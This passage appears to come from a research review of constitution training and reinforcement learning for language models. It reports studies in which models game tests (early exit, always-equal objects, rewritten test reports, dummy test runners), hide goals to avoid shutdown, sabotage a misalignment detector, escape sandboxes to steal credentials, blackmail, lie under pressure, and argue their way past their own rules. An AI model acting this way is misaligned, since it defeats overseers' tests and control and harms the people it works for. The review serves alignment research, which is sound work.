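Honesty, which the constitution requires, developed differently. The researchers measured it with MASK, a test that pressures a model to say something it believes is false. Lying fell after the documents and SFT, then returned almost to its original rate after RL with the judge. This is probably because a judge can easily tell whether an answer recommends cheddar but often can't tell whether the model believes what it says. The judge read only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it, so a plausible falsehood could get full marks. The training questions were also everyday requests that seldom gave the model a reason to lie. But the judge may not be the cause, since later RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks also raised the rate of lying.

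RL also did not improve results on the agentic misalignment test. The original model took the harmful action in 2.4% of runs. After all three stages, the rate was 3.7% for the model with the value-grounded constitution, 6.5% for the one with bare rules and 9.6% for the one with assigned rules. Only the last two rates are clearly higher than the original model's.

The SFT data could be the cause. In one scenario, an outsider asks for confidential technical documents. The original gpt-oss-20b reasons that sending them might violate policy and declines, while the model with assigned rules forwards them. When Khursheed and colleagues prepared the SFT examples, they removed any whose reasoning relied on OpenAI's built-in policy, so that the model would follow only the new constitution. This may have weakened a habit of considering policy that had helped the model avoid harmful actions. If so,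 SFT caused the problem, and 60 steps of scoring on single-turn questions did not fix it.

On some measures, SFT left little room for the judge's rewards to improve the model. The original model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of dangerous requests disguised as mathematics problems, while the trained models did so for at most 1.4%, both after SFT and after RL. Document training lowered scores for scientific knowledge and for following instructions, but RL restored them to nearly their original level, perhaps because each step also rewarded correct mathematics and code.

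### An experiment that would isolate the penalty

In each of these comparisons, something else changes along with the penalty. Bai and colleagues added RL on top of SFT, but also used new prompts and human judgments. Khursheed and colleagues also added RL on top of SFT, with a new judge. Jagadeesh and colleagues matched compute carefully but had no version trained by imitation. Google DeepMind had one but used a fixed set of rejected answers. Wen and colleagues compared GRPO with constitutional distillation, but this doesn't isolate the penalty either, because distillation also lowered the probability of some of the student's own tokens.

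The models and judges also vary too much to compare results across papers. gpt-oss-20b is a small model that already behaved well on several tests, while OpenAI's experiment used a far larger training pipeline. Scoring can look effective or useless depending on how well the judge recognises good conduct.

A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model, using the same constitution and the same judge. At every step, each copy would write 16 new answers to each prompt, and the judge would mark them. One copy would learn to imitate only the answers that passed, while the other would train on all 16 with GRPO, including its penalties. Both would get the same amount of compute and updates of the same strength. Zhu and colleagues separated rewards from penalties in a similar way for mathematics.

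A third copy would learn to imitate answers that another model had rewritten to fit the constitution, without having its own answers scored. If it behaved as well as the GRPO copy in unfamiliar situations, such as the agentic misalignment test, better examples could replace penalties. If it behaved well in conversation but worse as an agent, the next step would be to find which of its mistakes the rewritten answers did not cover.

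## Permitting an exploit in writing instead of penalising it

A constitution judge scores conduct directly, but RL for capabilities often uses simpler scorers, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. These scorers leave room for reward hacking. In Python, for example, a program that calls `sys.exit(0)` before the tests run exits with the success code, and a scorer that checks only the exit code counts that as a pass.

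A model that learns to hack may also become dishonest or harmful in settings unrelated to code, a case of emergent misalignment. A developer can penalise only the hacks it detects. In a hypothetical example, an honest attempt at a hard problem passes 10% of the time, a hack always passes, and a monitor catches 80% of hacks and scores them zero. A hack earns 0.2 on average and an honest attempt 0.1, so training still favours hacking. If the developer lowers the score of a detected hack to −1, hacking earns −0.6 on average, but any type of hack that the monitor always misses still earns 1.

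In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the reward unchanged but adds a sentence to the training prompt saying that the exploit is acceptable in this setting. The developer removes that sentence when training ends.

### Anthropic's experiment on hackable coding tasks

The best-known test of this idea in RL is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They used either prompts or synthetic documents to tell a pretrained model about several ways to cheat, and trained it on real programming environments from Anthropic's pipeline. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe three of the hacks: the early exit, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and rewriting the test report so that it records a pass.

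The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in other situations, although the researchers had never trained it to deceive anyone. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, so it claimed that it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

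*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that three measures prevented most of this. The first was to stop the model from hacking at all, which works but requires the developer to close or police every loophole. The second was safety training with RLHF, provided that it covered diverse situations. RLHF on ordinary chat made the model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned when it worked as a programming agent.

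The third was inoculation prompting. Models still learned to hack when the prompt permitted it, but they became far less misaligned elsewhere. Prompts that strictly warned against hacking produced the most misalignment, because models were rewarded for behaviour they had just been told was wrong. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting when training Claude, as a backstop for hacks that escape detection.

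### Why permission might change what a model learns

A sentence in the prompt permitting a hack doesn't change the score the hack receives. So training still makes the model more likely to use the hack when the prompt permits it, but how much else training changes in the model is an open question.

*Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* (2026) explains the effect by the kinds of AI a model learns about in pretraining. These include good AIs and malicious ones, but very few that exploit flawed tests and are otherwise good. If the model then finds itself hacking, malice is the most familiar explanation. The table applies the same kind of calculation as in the cheese example, using invented numbers. A good AI hacks 0.1% of the time if the prompt doesn't mention hacking, 0.01% if the prompt forbids it and 50% if the prompt permits it. A malicious AI hacks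 50% of the time whatever the prompt says. An otherwise good AI that exploits flawed tests also hacks 50% of the time, unless the prompt forbids it, in which case the rate falls to 0.01%, as for the good AI.

| Situation | Good, avoids hacks | Good, but exploits flawed tests | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| After a hack that the prompt doesn't mention | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
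| After a hack that the prompt forbids | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| After a hack that the prompt permits | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

With permission, a hack says nothing about the model's character, because a good AI would do the same.

Two groups published the method for SFT in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added a short instruction during training to deliberately bring out an unwanted trait. The trained model showed the trait much less once they removed the instruction. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained the small model Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than one trained without the request.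 With two of the four wordings, it also solved more than it had before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

However, the wording matters a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer to a mathematics problem was always right. Telling the model to "behave as if" the answer was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit.

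### Mixed results outside Anthropic

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the RL experiment with open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. The models hacked consistently but became misaligned inconsistently. In the runs with hints in the prompt, the worst models had an average misalignment rate of only about 4% to 6%, though one of them framed a colleague in 27% of runs of one test. They also tried six prompt wordings on the smallest Olmo model and found no clear benefit from permission. On two tests, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts. They used a KL penalty in these runs, which later experiments suggested can reduce emergent misalignment, so the wording may have had little misalignment to prevent.

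Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wider range of hackable tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. Yet neither model became more misaligned on tests of character or agentic conduct, even when prompts called hacking a sign of a broken, misaligned model. Both models did become misaligned after SFT on bad examples. The difference may be because these two models discovered the hacks by themselves, without the documents or hints that might have led them to see hacking as a single, suspect trait.

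The benefit of permission therefore depends on whether a model already connects hacking with bad character. If it doesn't, permission may have nothing to prevent.

### Moving the permission into documents

A permission in the prompt helps only in training runs where a developer thought to include it. If a model could learn from documents beforehand that hacking is compatible with good character, that might protect it in later training that nobody is watching. In the invented example above, raising the prior probability of a good AI that exploits flawed tests from 0.001 to 0.05 would cut the probability of malice after a hack the prompt didn't mention from 0.77 to 0.16.

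In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) moved only part of the permission into documents. They added an invented word to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on 300 million tokens about AIs that misbehave in a quarantine mode named by that word but behave well outside it. In one document, a user has jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI advises rest and ibuprofen. In a note, a researcher explains that the AI would have recommended emergency care outside the mode.

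The researchers then fine-tuned the model, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the invented word in the system prompt. The advice stood in for bad training data in general and involved no reward hacking. When tested without the word, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the documents. On six broader tests, its misalignment rate was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests.

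Results were less uniform when the researchers used RL to reward dangerous advice. Training on documents that covered several kinds of misconduct kept misalignment low in every run, whereas inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But inoculation prompting did better when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions. The models trained on documents had partly learned to associate misconduct with the format, and they misbehaved more when test questions included similar instructions.

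More documents did not always help. The researchers trained nine copies on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of these documents. The smallest amount had little effect. Misalignment was lowest at 300 million tokens, with 26% risky advice and 19% on the broader tests, and rose to 38% and 26% at 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that extra documents can hurt because models learn the AI misconduct in them more readily than the condition that it happens only in quarantine. The best settings for the 120-billion-parameter model also didn't transfer well to smaller and larger models in the same family.

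The model also sometimes behaved as if it were in the mode when prompts hinted at the mode in ordinary English, without using the invented word.

| Test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

With the last prompt, the model gave risky advice about as often as the model without the documents did under an ordinary prompt.

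### When documents alone carry the permission

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) permitted reward hacking only in training documents. The RL prompts described the hacks without indicating whether they were acceptable. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a way for AIs to help developers find flaws in their tests. One is a magazine article dated 2035 about how researchers came to welcome reward hacking. The model seemed to accept the idea. It endorsed hacking when asked directly, maintained this view in debates, and judged its own hacked solutions more favourably than the original model did.

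Jose and Stastny then used GRPO to train the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests that rewarded hacks and failed honest solutions. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1, averaging eight ratings by an automated auditor and two agentic tests. The four runs with documents in which the model learned to hack scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores in the group with documents, so the probability of this result by chance is about 0.008.

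Part of the gap existed before RL. The documents alone raised the rate of misconduct on one agentic test, a blackmail scenario, from about zero to about 90%, for reasons the researchers do not fully understand. They therefore repeated the comparison without that test.

| Model | Before RL | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

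The increase during RL was about four times as large with the documents as without them. By contrast, a permissive prompt kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to hack. One such prompt said that "reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Permissive prompts also helped the model trained on the documents, though one of the two wordings was unreliable for that model.

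Documents can influence what a model learns from hacking. In a control experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote documents claiming that AIs that hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Neither these documents nor hacking alone had much effect on the model's ethical reasoning, but together they made it markedly more consequentialist. The researchers conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They suspect their permissive documents even strengthened that link. This would fit O'Brien and colleagues' explanation for the harm from extra data, since a document that argues against a connection also repeats it.

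The experiment used one model and one set of tasks, and it updated only a small set of added parameters. A larger or more specific collection of documents might work better. But the result shows that a model's stated beliefs can be a misleading measure of success, because every test of those beliefs suggested that the documents had worked. In O'Brien and colleagues' more successful version, the training prompt still invoked the permission when the model performed the rewarded act, and the documents only explained what the invented word meant.

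### The exploit is still learned

Even when inoculation works, training still rewards hacking, so the model keeps learning to do it. Permission can speed this up, and under GRPO it can also lead to penalties for honest attempts. When most answers to a problem pass by hacking the tests, the few honest attempts that fail get large negative advantages. Once every answer passes this way, the model learns nothing more from the problem, including how to solve it.

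Models vary in how much they keep exploiting once the permission is removed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small Qwen models with a sentence that encouraged them to use a loophole. They exploited it nearly 100% of the time during training and almost never once the sentence was removed. But *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* notes that the inoculated models of MacDiarmid and colleagues still hacked after training and remained somewhat misaligned. It adds that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic probably trained with inoculation prompts, still hacks on impossible tasks and sometimes on possible ones.

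Misconduct may also persist but appear only under certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model seemed well behaved with no system prompt, but some harmless prompts brought the misalignment back, including one telling it to be a truth-seeking AI. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own answers, as it does in RL. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time under the exact training prompt, compared with 21.6% when trained on another model's answers. The version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned replies under prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt.

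A developer must also know roughly what to permit. In an earlier post, *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, Jose found that complex traits could require very detailed prompts. In one case, the only prompt that worked borrowed heavily from the instructions used to generate the bad data. Penalties have a similar weakness, because the developer must detect a hack to penalise it. Inoculation requires less knowledge, since one sentence can cover many hacks of a known type, but it may do little against a type nobody anticipated.

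Permission may be least useful when the wider misconduct is itself a way to score well. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 hackable environments. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It seemed aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy. The model seems to have learned to pursue a high score by any means, rather than to have concluded that it is evil. Telling such a model that cheating is acceptable might keep it from becoming malicious in general, but it would still learn from the reward to do whatever satisfies the grader. One of the researchers still recommends inoculation prompting, alongside closing loopholes and monitoring training.

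## What later reward training does to principle-taught dispositions

Developers usually follow training on principles with RL for coding, mathematics and tool use, so a disposition taught through text is only useful if it survives the later rewards. Its survival depends largely on whether those rewards favour following the principles, favour breaking them, or are unrelated to them.

### Rewards that favour the same values

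Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model and ran the same RL on each.

| Version | Documents about the constitution | Fine-tuning before RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic chat and agentic data, mostly mathematics and coding, with a little safety data |
| 2 | Yes | The same generic data |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behaviour |
| 4 | Yes | Answers to users' questions about the model's values, in line with the constitution |

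The researchers rewarded harmlessness during RL because such rewards were the most likely to reduce misalignment, and so gave the first version its best chance of catching up. Kutasov and colleagues report that the versions that were more aligned before RL still kept their lead throughout the run, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably. All of them continued to improve.

The effects of documents and rewards therefore seem to add up. In another run, the researchers used a scaled-down version of Anthropic's safety training on a model of the same size. The model's agentic misalignment rate fell only slightly and levelled off early, so more of the same reward training would probably not have replaced the documents. RL also improved the models' recall of the constitution but not their alignment scores on open-ended questions, which remains unexplained.

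Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods "are not a replacement for good RL training", and that fully aligning a model will also require rewards consistent with the constitution. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test, but their training also included rewards for good conduct.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with the principles

A March 2026 OpenAI study of how far document training generalises came close to testing whether values taught through text alone survive RL for capabilities. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well when tempted, and another on a similar amount about AIs that behave badly. A third copy received neither set of documents.

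The documents included news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. In one, an AI that monitors a data centre chooses honesty over deception. In another, a monitor finds a security flaw and does not report it. All three copies then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

The documents clearly affected scores on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. The copy trained on documents about good AIs did best, and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did worst. But those two copies scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did better on a sixth, which measures concern for human well-being. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tests, which covered secret rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks.

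RL may have erased the documents' effect, but the documents may also have had little influence on distant situations to begin with. They were fictional scenarios about AIs in general rather than a specification of how this model should behave, and no example answers linked them to the model's own conduct. The remaining chat test was a version of the blackmail scenario, which both companies used, and on it documents about good AIs helped in OpenAI's experiment too. The copy trained on them behaved better than the copy trained on documents about bad AIs, and both behaved better than the copy trained on neither.

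The models' scores improved on every chat test except blackmail during RL with capability rewards, although none of the rewards concerned safety. Both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the third copy on all the chat tests. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly, may make the subject more salient to a model and help it learn good behavior from RL.

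Another result suggests that good conduct can survive capability training. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. Khursheed and colleagues report that the effects of this training degraded only slightly under further RL for capabilities. But deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first described it, includes RL scored against a written policy, so the result doesn't show that the effects of training on text alone would have lasted as well.

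A reward that is neutral between two motives can also end up favouring one of them. Baines and colleagues trained the pretrained version of Gemma 4 26B on their ship charter, then added the resulting parameter changes to the public chat version. They then trained the chat version on assignments where the same crew satisfies both the charter and the profit motive. With SFT, the charter documents made the model much more likely to follow the charter when the motives later conflicted. The paper reports a gain of 34 percentage points in one place, but its full results imply 20. With a variant of GRPO and no reasoning before the answer, the gain was only 8 points, and the model mostly chose the profitable crew.

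This may have happened because the charter, with three qualifications to check and up to four tie-breaks, is harder to apply than a rule to pick the cheapest crew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model finds the right crew 90% of the time by price and 60% of the time by the charter. If it uses each method half the time, its average score is 0.75. Before normalisation, answers based on price then have an average advantage of +0.15 and answers based on the charter −0.15. RL would penalise use of the charter because it is harder, even though correct answers based on it earn full reward. SFT avoids this because every example already contains the right crew.

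The results with reasoning fit this explanation fairly well. When the model could reason before answering, the charter documents gave it a moderate advantage before RL, and 256 steps of RL reduced that advantage only slightly. But the model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the profitable crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

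Khursheed and colleagues also ran neutral RL on the versions of gpt-oss-20b trained on the assigned and value-grounded constitutions. The tasks were ordinary bug fixes, and the model could not edit their tests.

| Measure | Assigned rules, before → after | Value-grounded rules, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in the agentic misalignment test | 9.6% → 7.0% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Lying under pressure | 18.6% → 25.2% | 18.2% → 22.7% |
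| Choosing the American company | nearly 100% → 59.5% | nearly 100% → 77.0% |

After fifty steps of training on bug-fixing, the models were no more harmful as agents, but they lied more and their preference for American companies weakened. In another control, where RL never rewarded a harmful answer, the models still chose the constitution's favoured cheeses at least 90% of the time, but in some runs they chose the American company only 19% of the time. Ordinary RL can therefore weaken one disposition taught by a constitution and leave another almost intact. Each bug-fixing result comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

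### A few examples that point the other way

Real training data will probably contain some mistakes, and Baines and colleagues found that a small number can change what a model does. In their main ship experiment, all 8,192 fine-tuning examples fitted both motives, and GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after reading about it. When the researchers replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher breaks the charter to choose the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. This later training was SFT, so the documents lost most of their influence without any rewards or penalties.

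The table shows how often each model followed the charter when the two motives conflicted.

| Documents read first | All examples fit both motives | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Profit, 190 million tokens | 5% | 0% | 38% |

After training on the conflicting examples, the model that had read five times as many charter documents followed the charter only four percentage points more often. Conflicting examples also shifted the model that had read about profit, though less completely. When 2% of the examples favoured the charter, that model followed the charter 38% of the time but still chose the profitable crew 46% of the time.

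Conflicting examples can have this effect even at 2% of the data, because the other 8,028 examples fit both motives and so don't favour either. A model that always maximises profit fits all 8,192 examples, while one that always follows the charter gets 164 wrong. To apply the earlier probability calculation, suppose that the documents make the charter nine times as plausible as profit, and that each conflicting example is only 3% more likely under the profit motive. Over 164 examples, this compounds to a factor of about 127, which leaves the charter with a probability of about 7%.

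RL on code may often have a similar structure. On most tasks, the same program solves the problem properly and passes the tests, and the two goals differ only where a few tests are flawed. If those tests reward cheating, they could have an effect far out of proportion to their number.

The conflicting examples also made the model more sensitive to price. It chose the charter's crew much less often as the researchers raised that crew's price, whereas without the examples it kept choosing that crew. Yet it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before. Both sets of documents still lost influence when the conflict was balanced, with 10% of the examples favouring the charter and 10% favouring profit.

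Documents gave more protection when most of the examples clearly demonstrated the principles. When Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' work on agentic misalignment, they also replaced some of the example answers with ones that opposed the specification. For Qwen2.5-32B, the misalignment rates were as follows:

| Share of opposing answers | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
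| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

When 2% of the training answers opposed the specification, the model trained on the documents still had a lower misalignment rate than the other model had with no opposing answers. But its rate rose by 25 percentage points, compared with 21 for the other model, so the documents had not made it less sensitive to opposing answers. With 20% opposing answers, its misalignment rate was 67%, about the same as before any of this training. Qwen3-32B was harder to change, and returned to its original rate of 51% only when 80% of the answers opposed the specification.

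Li and colleagues had found their method more robust to opposing answers. But in the figure that supports this, the Qwen2.5 model with documents starts at a misalignment rate of about 50% before any opposing answers, instead of the 5% they report elsewhere, so it has little room to get worse. The replication by Baines and colleagues is only partial because they had to recreate the opposing answers and the training code, which Li and colleagues did not release.

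### Rewards for breaking the rules

Khursheed and colleagues went further and rewarded models for breaking their constitution. They used RL to train the original gpt-oss-20b and constitution-trained versions of it on harmful requests in two forms, one in plain words and one rewritten as a mathematics problem. A judge rewarded full answers to the rewritten requests and penalised answers to the plain ones. They then tested the models on 313 new requests. The table shows how many of the rewritten ones received a seriously harmful answer.

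| Model | Before this RL | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Constitution-trained | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Constitution-trained, with the constitution judge scoring the other prompts | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Training on the constitution delayed the change but did not prevent it. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on other prompts delayed it further, but by the end they gave harmful answers to more than half of the rewritten requests. They still refused nearly all the plain requests, so a safety test that used only ordinary wording would have missed the problem.

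The rule against harm does not seem to have caused the delay. The researchers trained another model on a constitution without that rule, and after 60 steps it answered 59% of the rewritten requests harmfully, within the range of the models that had the rule. A simpler explanation is that the constitution-trained models started with fewer harmful answers for RL to reinforce. The training sampled 16 answers to each prompt. If each answer had an 8% chance of being harmful, about 74% of prompts would get at least one harmful answer, compared with about 15% if the chance were 1%.

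But a low starting rate doesn't protect a model for long. In a separate run, the signal was an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. The original gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to such requests in testing, but after 150 steps of RL it answered 96% of them harmfully.

The experiment also provides evidence on whether penalties make principles last longer. Some runs started from models that had learned the constitution through documents and SFT, and others from models that had also been through RL with the constitution judge. Both groups ended up about equally harmful, so sixty steps of scoring, with the penalties that GRPO involves, added no visible resistance. OpenAI's trait-trained model did resist harmful fine-tuning, but it had gone through a much larger RL run, and the fine-tuning used examples instead of rewards.

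### Arguing that the rules do not apply

Constitution-trained models also reasoned differently before giving harmful answers. After 120 steps, 92% of their harmful answers followed reasoning that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. One model described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". Another, when a user asked about making purchases with stolen credit card details, cited the rule against serious harm but concluded that a "non-lethal crime" did not break it. The original model often treated such requests as ordinary optimisation problems and gave no justification.

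Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which means arguing towards a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach. The training plausibly explains it. The constitution-trained models had learned to consider their rules before answering, but the new reward gave high scores only to responses that answered the request. A model that concluded its rules forbade an answer refused and scored low, while finding a loophole let it answer and score high. Training could therefore preserve the habit of checking the rules while changing the conclusion, even though the judge never read the reasoning.

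If this is right, explicit principles do not protect a model just because it keeps thinking about them. The researchers tried reminding the model by putting the constitution back in the prompt or by starting its reasoning with a sentence about checking the request against the constitution. Both reminders reduced harmful answers in nearly every run, but most of the effect of the RL remained, as this account would predict.

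Khursheed and colleagues cite similar findings by Colognese and Ward (2026), who gave models characters that favored cheating, opposed it or were neutral, and then rewarded all of them for hacking. The models that learned to hack despite having characters opposed to cheating showed more motivated reasoning.

### Rewards for cheating on code

Rewarding harmful answers to disguised requests is deliberately artificial. Khursheed and colleagues also used a more realistic form of opposing RL, with coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. After 50 training steps, they tested the models on programming problems whose tests contradict the task. The instructions told the models to stop and report such tests, so a model could pass only by cheating.

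On one set of these problems, RL raised the original model's hacking rate from 3% to 38%. After the same RL, the model with assigned rules averaged 52% and the one with value-grounded rules averaged 13%. The researchers found that this gap was within the variation between repeated runs, so it is not good evidence that the value-grounded constitution helped. Both models learned to game evaluations even though their constitutions explicitly forbid it. Monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' hacks than of the original model's, mostly because the models hacked different tasks. Documents that present hacking as acceptable, like those of Jose and Stastny, had not solved the problem either.

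The researchers then tried to preserve the constitution's effect during this RL. They devoted about a quarter of the training text to questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, and had the constitution judge score the answers. The models hacked the coding problems as much as before. On single-turn tasks with an exploitable marking scheme, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it uses words like "grateful", they hacked 24% to 26% of the time, compared with 37% for models that got ordinary chat questions instead. Scoring these conversational answers therefore reduced hacking in other short exchanges, but not when the model worked as a programming agent. Anthropic had found the same gap in Claude 4.

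Using more constitution questions, or ones that require the model to write and test code, might work better. Every coding task in this training was hackable, and half of the prompts in the other experiment used the mathematical format, so real training would normally put much less pressure on the constitution. The researchers used a single 20-billion-parameter model and trained only a small set of added parameters.

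Some effects of constitution training persisted after RL that rewarded opposing behavior. After RL that rewarded hacking on code, the constitution-trained models still hacked the single-turn tasks about half as often as the original model. After RL that rewarded harmful answers, the original model lied more under pressure, while the constitution-trained models lied only slightly more. The preference for certain cheeses mostly persisted after both kinds of RL, though in one run it fell to 46%.

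RL on the disguised harmful requests also made every model take more harmful actions in the agentic misalignment test, even though that test contains no mathematics problems. In a control that replaced these requests with harmless ones, the rate of harmful actions was 6 to 11 percentage points lower, so most of the increase seems to come from rewarding harmful answers, not from RL itself.

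## Whether models hold their principles or only recite them

A model can know its constitution, endorse it when asked, and still act against it. For example, Baines and colleagues' ship-assignment model still endorsed its charter after a few conflicting examples had taught it to choose profit. Researchers therefore use several kinds of test, and a model not disposed to follow its constitution could do well on any one of them.

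| Test | What the model does | How it could do well without the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | States the principles | It has memorised the text |
| Open questions | Gives opinions about values | It has learned which opinions sound right |
| Choices between traits | Adopts one of two traits or principles | The preference holds only when nothing is at stake |
| Multi-turn audit | Talks to a second model that tries to make it break a principle | The auditor misses its weak point |
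| Tempting scenario | Works as an agent with a harmful shortcut available | It suspects a test, or can't use the tools |

### Knowing the principles

In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its prompt. As Willison recounts, Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The recitation showed that Opus 4.5 had learned the text, but not that the model acted on it.

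Google DeepMind measured this kind of knowledge in its work on Gemini 3 Flash. The team asked the model abstract questions, such as "What are three important values?", so that it had to recall its traits without applying them. A language model then scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it matched a trait in the team's document. If Gemini listed honesty, curiosity and speed, and these scored 2, 1 and 0, its average would be 1.

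The team's first models trained on documents were better at naming the traits but did not yet show them reliably in conversation. Training on documents also raised recall much more than SFT alone did, although SFT improved behaviour more consistently. Recall scores are therefore a poor substitute for testing behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between recall and behavior. Their document-trained models that recalled the constitution best also blackmailed less and gave better answers to open-ended questions about values.

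But the amount of training text alone could produce a strong correlation. Suppose recall and good conduct each correlate at 0.9 with the amount of text. They would then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, even if recall did not predict conduct among models trained on the same amount. Comparing models trained on the same amount of text would show how much of the correlation remains.

### Endorsing the principles

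Anthropic also asks its models whether they endorse the constitution. According to a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Mythos Preview endorsed it in the first sentence of all 25 responses. Claude Opus 4.6 also endorsed it consistently, but only after discussing tensions in it. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of responses and Haiku 4.5 in 16%.

These endorsement rates are a poor guide to how models behave. Haiku 4.5 rarely endorsed the constitution but had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test, although Anthropic had trained it on near copies of that test. Every response from Mythos Preview also included the caveat that training on the constitution had presumably shaped the model's opinion of it. If training can produce endorsement directly, endorsement is weak evidence that a model would follow the principles when that means giving something up.

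Models' answers about their values can also depend on how the question is worded. Kutasov and colleagues found a gap between models' answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". They take this as a sign that the models do not fully identify with the Claude character. Adding high-quality answers in line with the constitution to the SFT data did not remove the gap, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it.

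A model could learn about Claude from documents as a reader learns about a character in a novel, without learning to speak as that character. This would fit the earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the prompt gave the AI a different name. But the answer to "what do you think" is also a self-report, so a model that answers the same way for itself as for Claude could still behave badly.

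### Choosing between traits

Maiya and colleagues wanted a measure that does not depend on self-reports, because earlier research had found that models' self-reports correlate only weakly with the personalities people see in them. They gave a model two single-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user message, and a judge model decided which trait the answer showed.

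The traits came from a list of about 150. From 25,000 of these choices, the researchers calculated an Elo score for each trait, as in chess ratings. In the standard Elo formula, the probability that the model chooses trait A over trait B is

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

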